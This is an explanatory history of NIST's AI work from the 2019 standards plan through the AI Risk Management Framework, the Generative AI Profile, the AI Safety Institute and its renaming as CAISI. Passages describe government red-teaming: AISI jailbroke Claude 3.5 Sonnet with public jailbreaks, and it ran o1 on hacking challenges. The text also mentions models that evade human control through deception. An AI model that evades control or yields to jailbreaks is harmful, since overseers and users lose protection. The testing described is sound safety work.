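# NIST's directors and AI leaders, from the AI Risk Management Framework to CAISI

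## NIST, its director and the making of the AI Risk Management Framework, 2017 to January 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and voluntary standards. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the country's best-known guidance on handling the risks of artificial intelligence. NIST also houses the federal center that tests advanced AI models. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice. NIST cannot require companies to follow the framework or submit models for testing, and its directors have worked within that limit through three administrations.

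### What NIST does and who runs it

Much of NIST's work concerns physical measurement. *NIST Strategy Overview* (Szakal, 2026) reports nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 standard reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. NIST also helps write technical standards, which are documents that set out common definitions, test methods or product characteristics. In the United States, private bodies write most of these standards, and federal staff contribute expertise. A voluntary standard becomes binding only when someone with authority adopts it, for example when a regulator writes it into a rule or an agency requires it in a contract.

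NIST has no regulatory authority of its own over AI. It calls itself "a non-regulatory agency" in *Our Leadership Team*. In the section of federal law on NIST's AI work, Congress directs it to support research, develop guidance and take part in standards bodies, but gives it no power to license a model, inspect a developer or impose a fine.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the president, with the Senate's consent, appoints an under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, who serves as NIST director. The director supervises the institute and reports directly to the commerce secretary. The secretary appoints NIST's other officers and employees, except for up to 15 technical experts whom the director may choose under a 2022 provision. When the director's post is vacant, another official serves as acting director. The dates below come from NIST's *Directors of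 the National Bureau of Standards* and, for the handover to Arvind Raman, from NIST (2026).

| Head of NIST | Status | Term | Previous or concurrent post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Copan | Director | October 2017 – January 2021 | Head of IP Engineering Group Corporation |
| James Olthoff | Acting | January 2021 – April 2022 | NIST associate director for laboratory programs |
| Laurie Locascio | Director | April 2022 – December 2024 | Vice president for research, University of Maryland |
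| Charles Romine | Acting | December 2024 – January 2025 | NIST associate director for laboratory programs |
| Craig Burkhardt | Acting | January 2025 – June 2026 | NIST deputy director |
| Arvind Raman | Director | Since 30 June 2026 | Dean of engineering, Purdue University |

Acting directors ran NIST for about half the time between Copan's departure and Raman's swearing-in. The first took over in the month that Congress's order for an AI risk framework became law.

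### Copan, the 2019 plan and the order from Congress

President Donald Trump nominated Copan in 2017. FCW's *Walter Copan tapped to lead NIST* (2017) described him as a former executive of Brookhaven National Laboratory with expertise in intellectual property and technology transfer, which means moving inventions from laboratories into commercial use.

NIST was formally assigned work on AI standards on 11 February 2019, when Trump issued the *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* to keep the United States ahead in AI research and deployment. The order directed the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards and related tools in support of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

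Copan described NIST's role in a statement that NIST (2019) published three days later. He said it was "a key to adoption and acceptance" that people see AI as trustworthy. In his account, the industry needed trust to grow, and NIST could help build it through measurement. NIST would carry out foundational research to inform standards, and support standards that reflected federal priorities for innovation and public confidence. He claimed no role for NIST in approving or restricting products.

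NIST sought public input on 1 May with a request for information, *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), which covered the state of AI standards, the obstacles to them and the areas where federal agencies should be involved. A draft plan followed in July. More than 40 organizations commented on it, according to Inside Privacy (2019), and NIST submitted the final version on 9 August. The plan's first author, Elham Tabassi, wrote it with Carnahan and other colleagues and later led the drafting of the AI RMF.

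NIST's plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), named nine areas in which AI needed standards. Five were technical groundwork: shared terms, data, metrics, networking, and ways to test a system's performance and report the results. The other four were people's interaction with AI, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. Communications standards were already in wide use, but standards bodies were only starting to consider trustworthiness, and NIST conceded that the ability to measure it was limited. NIST also considered it unclear whether there was yet enough science to write standards on societal and ethical issues.

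Partly because of that uncertainty, NIST argued that a standard could come too early and fix in place a technology that nobody yet understood well, or come too late and fail because incumbent companies had already built around something else. It therefore recommended coordination among agencies, research on how to put trustworthiness into standards, partnerships with industry, and engagement abroad. Agencies could choose among four levels of involvement in any given standard, from monitoring it to leading it. The private sector would keep its leading role, unlike in countries where the government manages standards centrally.

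A congressional committee told the Commerce Department to report on its steps to carry out the plan, and NIST responded with a report. Then, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress directed the NIST director to work with public and private organizations to develop, within two years, a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and to update it periodically.

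The law, now in the U.S. Code, required the framework to provide guidelines and methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks. The framework also had to include common definitions and case studies, draw on industry practice, and align with international standards where appropriate. Congress barred NIST from using it to require specific technology products or services.

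The 2019 plan had tied trustworthiness standards to accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. Congress added privacy, transparency, fairness, bias and ethics, among others, to the qualities NIST had to define, so NIST now had to work on some of the questions whose scientific basis it had doubted. Congress authorized $64 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million over five years. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

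The Trump administration also issued an executive order on 3 December 2020 that set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI. NIST later reflected these principles in the AI RMF, according to its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*.

### Drafting under Olthoff and Locascio

Copan left in January 2021, so James Olthoff, who ran NIST's laboratory programs, also took on the director's duties and initially oversaw the two-year task. NIST gathered responses to a formal request for information and comments on a concept paper, then released a first draft on 17 March 2022, together with guidance on bias in AI. Locascio became director the following month. According to NIST, she had worked there for 31 years, rising from research biomedical engineer to head of its Material Measurement Laboratory, before leaving for the University of Maryland in 2017. NIST released the second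 draft under her on 18 August 2022.

NIST also held three workshops and many small meetings before releasing version 1.0. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* gives the release date as 26 January 2023, just over three weeks past the two-year mark.

No round of comment changed the framework's main attributes, which NIST had listed when work began. Among them were that the framework should be voluntary, non-prescriptive and usable under any legal regime. Congress had already decided that it would be voluntary.

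NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the project, and the agency cites the finished text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, as Tabassi (2023). Tabassi links the 2019 plan to the 2023 framework, a period in which the agency had three heads. The framework explains the sources of AI risk much more fully than the plan did. It describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that their risks arise from code and data in combination with the people who operate a system, the purposes they use it for and the society around them. Two organizations can therefore run the same model and face different risks, and even a careful laboratory test may miss problems that appear only in use.

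### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event will occur and the magnitude of its consequences. The consequences may be good or bad, and they may affect individuals, groups, organizations, society or the planet. The framework gives no formula for combining probability and magnitude, and no unit for the result. NIST says risk is hard to measure because experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, a system's risks can change over its lifetime, and a developer may not tell the buyer how it measured them.

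The framework names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists unauthorized access and use, and it can withstand unexpected adverse events or degrade gracefully.
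- Accountable and transparent: people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which is a precondition for holding anyone to account.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system works and what its output means in context.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design helps to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation.
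- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination, which can arise without any prejudice on anyone's part.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency as related to all of them. Improving one characteristic can weaken another. Techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such tradeoffs but cannot resolve them, because the right balance depends on the values at stake.

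The second half of the framework divides risk management into four functions, which NIST breaks down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Purpose | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build the organization's rules, roles and culture for AI risk | Policies and procedures; accountability and training; workforce diversity and inclusion; a culture that considers and communicates risk; engagement with outside parties; third-party and supply-chain risks |
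| Map | Establish what the system is for and whom it may affect | Context; type of system; capabilities, benefits and costs; risks of components, including third-party ones; impacts on people and society |
| Measure | Test for risks and follow them over time | Methods and metrics; evaluation against the trustworthy characteristics; tracking of risks; feedback on whether the measurements work |
| Manage | Rank the risks and act on them | Priorities and responses; strategies to increase benefits and limit harm; third-party risks; treatment, recovery and communication plans |

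The Govern function applies across the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. After Govern, most users would start with Map, but the subcategories are not a checklist or a fixed sequence, and an organization with few resources may choose only some of them.

### A loan-screening model, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to use a model that scores loan applications, and to refuse applicants who score below a cutoff.

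Under Govern, the bank first identifies the laws that apply to the model and documents how it will meet them (Govern 1.1). It adds the model to an inventory of its AI systems and trains the staff who will work with it. Executives take responsibility for the decision to deploy (Govern 2.3). If the bank buys the model from a vendor, it also makes a plan in case the vendor's system fails.

Under Map, the bank writes down what the model is for, who will use it and in what setting. It records what the model cannot reliably judge and how loan officers will oversee it. It also lists the possible effects on applicants and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each (Map 5.1). For example, the bank might wrongly refuse a person who would have repaid, or lend to a person who then defaults, at a cost to the bank and perhaps the borrower. The bank determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning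 how much risk it will bear to reach its objectives (Map 1.5). By the end of this function, the bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

To put numbers on the model's errors under Measure, the bank might test it on 10,000 past loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,000. With a strict cutoff, the bank would have refused 900 (10%) of the borrowers who repaid and still lent to 300 of the 1,000 who defaulted. It would have wrongly refused 8% of good borrowers in one group (480 of 6,000) but 14% in another (420 of 3,000). A looser cutoff would have halved those rates, to 4% and 7%, but the bank would have lent to 500 of the defaulters.

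Under Measure 2.11, the bank evaluates fairness and bias, including this disparity, and documents the results. The bank should also note that its test is limited, because past loans include no one the bank turned away and new applicants may differ from past borrowers (Measure 2.5). People who did not build the model, or independent assessors, should take part in regular assessments. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it and gives applicants a way to report problems and appeal decisions.

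The framework gives no figure for judging the gap between the two groups, which is six percentage points at the strict cutoff and three at the loose one. A bank that tolerates a gap of five points would have to reject the strict cutoff, while one that tolerates ten could keep it. Both could document their choice, complete every subcategory and truthfully say they had followed the AI RMF. The bank also decides whether to compare wrongful refusals, as here, or approval rates. NIST leaves both the metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment, and states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. Under the framework, the bank should follow any limit already set by a law or an industry rule, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of its own where none exists.

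Under Manage, the bank decides whether to proceed (Manage 1.1) and ranks the risks. It may mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It might choose the looser cutoff and send borderline cases to a loan officer, or conclude that its existing method, without AI, works well enough (Manage 2.1). It documents the risks that remain, makes someone responsible for switching the model off if it goes wrong, and tells affected people about errors.

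NIST comes close to setting a hard limit in one case. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. But the organization decides when a risk has become unacceptable, and NIST cannot overrule it.

### What remained open in January 2023

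When NIST published the framework, no one had measured whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, and NIST listed that evaluation as future work. It also warned that using the AI RMF would not by itself give organizations the right incentives. Critics of voluntary guidance would criticize this weakness, even as some states wrote the framework into their laws. The text did not include the case studies that Congress had ordered. In March 2023 NIST opened an online resource center, which now links to examples of use. NIST promised a formal review by 2028, but the White House ordered changes in July 2025, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

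NIST proposed "profiles" that adapt the framework's four functions to one sector, use or technology. Its examples included hiring, fair housing and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In an appendix, NIST wrote that existing risk frameworks could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", which produces text, images and other content. The AI RMF itself did not address those risks separately.

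## The Generative AI Profile and the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to January 2025

Nine months after NIST published the AI RMF, President Joe Biden gave the agency a new list of AI tasks and a deadline. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he directed the commerce secretary to act through the NIST director, then Laurie Locascio, and to finish within 270 days. The tasks were:

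- a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI
- a companion to NIST's existing guidance on secure software, covering generative AI and "dual-use foundation models"
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws
- testing environments, developed with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation

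Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

Most of NIST's guidance would be voluntary, but Biden tied the red-teaming guidelines to a legal duty. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, the Commerce Department was to require developers of these models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden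 did not require models to reach a particular score on the tests.

NIST released four publications under the order on 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One was the Generative AI Profile, the companion to the AI RMF.

### Twelve risks and the actions attached to them

NIST credits the Profile to a public working group and eight staff members and guest researchers, including Tabassi. The Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

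| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats and incitement, or of advice on self-harm and crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorized use of personal data |
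| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the heavy computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it needlessly or becoming attached to it |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns |
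| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data, models or software that users cannot trace or check |

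NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw existing evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Weapons were a borderline case. Research at the time had found that language models were little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack, but NIST still advised monitoring the risk.

The rest of the Profile is mainly a list of suggested actions, each placed under a subcategory of the AI RMF and tagged with the risks it addresses. The label MS-2.5-003, for example, marks the third action under Measure 2.5. Many subcategories have no actions because the working group concentrated on four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed).

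Confabulation, often called hallucination, occurs when a language model produces a false answer, which can sound as confident as a true one. The model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment from patterns in its training data, and the result may be true or false. It may also invent citations or reasoning to support a wrong answer. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records, which could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

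Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers doctors' questions and cites medical studies. Under GV-1.3-002, the hospital sets minimum performance thresholds and uses them in deciding whether to launch. Under MS-2.5-003, staff verify the chatbot's citations before launch and during use. If they check 400 citations and find 12 that do not exist or do not support the answer, the error rate is 3%. NIST warns against extrapolating from narrow tests (MS-2.5-001), so the hospital would learn little about the chatbot's citations on cancer care from checking 400 in cardiology. The hospital should also evaluate the chatbot in real working conditions (MS-4.2-002).

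As with the bank's loan model, NIST lets the user set the limit, so a hospital could launch the chatbot if its limit were 5% but not if it were 1%.

### Contracts and laws as substitutes for enforcement

The main criticism of NIST's guidance is that it is not binding. A careless company can choose a threshold that its product already meets, or ignore the Profile. Defenders reply that guidance can become binding through contracts and laws, even if NIST never enforces it.

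Under Govern 6.1 of the Profile, Tabassi and the other contributors suggest that organizations' contracts with AI suppliers include quality standards, security requirements and the right to evaluate a supplier's processes. Under Govern 6.2, they suggest assigning liability for incidents and asking suppliers to disclose serious ones. A customer can sue a supplier that breaks such a contract. But small customers may lack the bargaining power to get these clauses, and the two parties still choose any numbers in them.

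Biden's order also set out steps that could have led from the voluntary framework to a federal mandate. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory. On that schedule, agencies would have been working on mandates by late December 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

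Texas and Colorado passed laws that reward companies for following NIST's guidance. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through internal review if it substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Colorado's AI act, as signed in May 2024, offered a defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework.

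These provisions give companies a legal reason to follow the guidance, something NIST could not do itself. But they mostly reward following a process, so the hospital that tolerates 5% false citations could presumably claim the credit as easily as the one that tolerates 1%. Legislatures can also delay or withdraw the credit, and in 2025 Colorado's lawmakers postponed their act before it took effect. The defenders are therefore right that voluntary guidance can acquire legal force, but NIST does not control when that happens or how long it lasts.

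### A safety institute inside NIST

Two days after Biden signed the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) through NIST. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and work with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's AI Safety Institute. Locascio said it would bring industry, civil society and government agencies together to build guidelines, tools and test environments.

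Although AISI was part of Locascio's agency, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its leaders. On 7 February 2024 she chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser on economic policy, as director and Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly would manage the institute and coordinate with the rest of the government, while Tabassi would lead its main technical programs. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly had helped write Biden's order. She said her first priority would be carrying out the tasks the order gave NIST.

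Outside organizations could join a consortium and contribute expertise in areas such as red-teaming and AI governance. Membership cost $1,000 a year, VentureBeat reported in February 2024. The consortium had about 280 members by the order's first anniversary, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help AISI, but Fortune (2025) noted that Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

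### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to AISI. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said the appointment came directly from Raimondo. One alleged that officials had rushed it through. Staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, and many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

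Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. While there, he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He had also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test advanced models independently of their developers.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive, since the agency was known for methodical measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". In a separate post, he argued that quick hiring should be celebrated because Biden's deadlines required it.

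VentureBeat did not name the objectors or say how many there were, and Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not commented when it published. Its report is therefore weak evidence of a staff revolt, but Kaushik's comments suggest a plausible disagreement about method. The Profile left out speculative risks, whereas Christiano's job would include testing for dangerous capabilities before anyone had used them to cause harm.

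Raimondo still named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* described his role as designing and conducting tests of advanced models, especially for capabilities of national security concern. In her published statement, Locascio said she was "very pleased" to welcome him and four other new leaders, but she did not address the reported objections.

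### The first disputes over money

Members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already objected to AISI's plans for research grants. In mid-December 2023, they wrote to NIST to criticize a lack of transparency and the absence of an announced competition for the grants, according to a Politico report that VentureBeat relayed. They were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the AI industry and effective altruism. They also questioned the field of AI safety research, whose findings they called "often self-referential", and noted that its researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

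The institute had no dedicated funding at that point. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the AI nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called it an "unfunded mandate" in an interview with VentureBeat and contrasted it with Britain's institute, whose funding she put at $100 million. A bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million in January 2024. In March, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up AISI. A year earlier, before the institute existed, Anthropic had urged Congress to provide $15 million for NIST's work on AI measurement and standards.

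Although Congress funded AISI, it cut NIST's overall budget for 2024 by about a tenth, to roughly $1.46 billion. Even the full $10 million for AISI was less than 1% of that. NIST also faced large repair costs. A National Academies committee had reported in 2023 that more than 60% of NIST's facilities fell short of federal standards for building condition. Poor buildings also hinder the agency's measurement work, because leaks and unstable temperatures can ruin precise experiments.

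Locascio said little about these constraints when she spoke for the institute. In the statements Commerce published when it announced AISI's founding and its two rounds of appointments, she praised the expertise of NIST's staff and the new leaders but did not mention money.

### Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release. On 29 August 2024 it announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI would work with the companies on research and join the British institute in suggesting safety improvements.

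The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. NIST did not announce any power for AISI to delay or block a release. Some legislators wanted to go further at the time, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) discussed the agreements alongside a controversial AI bill in California.

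AISI's first published joint test with Britain covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI tried to get past the model's safeguards using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that AISI succeeded in most cases. AISI noted that other systems had similar weaknesses.

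### How the institutes tested OpenAI's o1

The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. The two institutes ran separate experiments and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped AISI with the cyber tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

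For its cyber test, AISI used 40 public challenges from professional hacking competitions. In each, a contestant must exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. At each step, the institutes' software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag after 100 messages.

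AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). The average success rate per attempt was 35% for o1 and 30% for the best earlier model.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges, ten attempts each | US | 45% | 35% |
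| Cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, as a share of the best human improvement | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice-level figures come from the technical report. The summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 only 36% on those tasks and does not explain the difference. On biology questions, AISI found o1 roughly equal to the best earlier models, and better when it could use specialist software.

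The ten-point lead in the US cyber test is uncertain, because with only 40 challenges the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for each model's score. But both models faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any earlier model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. This supports the institutes' narrower conclusion that o1 was broadly on par with its predecessors, except for some additional ability in cryptography.

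The tests may also have understated what o1 could do. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools, and the institutes had limited time to adapt their software to it. US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the results as a sign of whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured some of its capabilities, but judging the risk would have required other evidence, such as how people would use it and how well its final safeguards worked.

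The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the company released o1 on 5 December 2024, but NIST did not publish its summary until 18 December. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the government tests but not their results. Locascio left NIST the same month. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that AISI had been set up to carry out, and no law specifically authorized the institute.

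## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI: a new mission and a smaller staff, 2025

AISI survived the revocation of Biden's order, but between December 2024 and March 2025 NIST lost its director, the head of AISI, and the lead author of the AI RMF.

### Departures and acting officials

Locascio left first, in December 2024 according to NIST, although *Trump Nominates Engineer Arvind Raman as Next NIST Director* (McKenzie, 2025) gives the date as January. Craig Burkhardt, the deputy director, then led NIST as acting director for 17 months. In June 2025 NIST presented its recent leadership changes to an outside advisory committee. Six of the seven officials listed in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) also held acting titles, including the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the head of the office that coordinates standards.

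Kelly left AISI on 5 February, two days short of a year after Raimondo named her director. In a farewell post reported by Insurance Journal (2025), she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". The new administration had not yet explained its plans for AISI. Tabassi moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which announced on 30 January that she would direct its work on AI and emerging technology from 10 March (Brookings, 2025).

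Christiano may have stayed longer. In November 2025, NIST's page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* still described him as head of AI safety at AISI. But the institute had changed its name five months earlier, so the page may have been out of date.

It is unclear who ran the center day to day after Kelly left. Neither the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement on the center's new mission nor Burkhardt's presentation a week later named a director. Chris Fall took over in April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), 14 months after Kelly left.

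### The cuts NIST planned and the cuts it made

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which supports American semiconductor research and manufacturing. Fortune put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400, so the plan would have cut about 15% of it.

The plan targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easier to dismiss. AISI was little more than a year old, and Axios concluded that the cuts would gut it. Lawfare warned that they would also undo part of a federal drive to recruit AI specialists, which had brought in 250 people by October 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but officials were still deciding how many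 to dismiss.

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2% of its workforce and one in seven of those it had reportedly planned to cut. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to fire people. The ruling concerned other agencies, but Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) quoted a dismissed employee who complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that several technology trade groups also raised concerns.

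All these figures cover NIST as a whole. Neither Axios nor Nextgov reported how many of the 73, if any, worked at AISI, and Axios later wrote that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. The 73 don't include people who resigned or retired early, so NIST lost more people in total. Losing Kelly and Tabassi probably mattered more to NIST's AI work than the March dismissals, which spared technical staff.

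### Lutnick's new mission for the institute

The Trump administration first considered a new name that kept the word "safety". Under a draft press release described in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, the body would have kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The table compares AISI's work with CAISI's tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

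| Subject | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and other capabilities | Tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Foreign models | Not among its announced tasks | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and possible use for foreign influence |
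| Work abroad | Cooperation with similar institutes, including joint tests with Britain | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and seek US dominance of AI standards |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, working with other agencies | The same, and industry's main contact for testing |

The testing program changed least. The focus on demonstrable risks had a precedent at NIST, which had left speculative risks out of the Generative AI Profile. But Lutnick dropped safety as the stated purpose. In February 2024 Tabassi had said that NIST was creating "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trustworthiness". In his statement, Lutnick used "safety" only in the institute's old name and did not mention trustworthiness. He told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems but did not give it the same task for American ones.

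Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been imposed under the guise of national security, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But AISI had set no binding standards, and developers' duty to report had ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes an event that evening at which Lutnick called CAISI a place where people would go "voluntarily". Working with AISI had also been voluntary.

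In an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI was to hold AI systems to national security standards while freeing innovators from them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, said it continued the institute's "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson was right about the tests of American models, which stayed voluntary and kept their main subjects. The institute's international work changed more, because it was founded partly to cooperate with other governments and now had instructions to resist their regulation.

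### The AI Action Plan and the framework's revision

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 added to these tasks. It directed CAISI to research and publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models, and NIST to revise the AI RMF. The plan also prompted NIST's work on AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. NIST held a workshop on such incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November it published the findings, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes. The proposed next steps included updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and creating new resources for model developers.

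Revising the AI RMF was more contentious. According to NIST, the White House ordered the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the six categories under the Govern function concerns workforce diversity and inclusion, so NIST would have to rewrite or delete it. The effect on the framework's treatment of fairness is harder to predict, because a narrow revision could keep Measure 2.11, under which the bank in the earlier example compared wrongful refusals, but a broad one might remove it.

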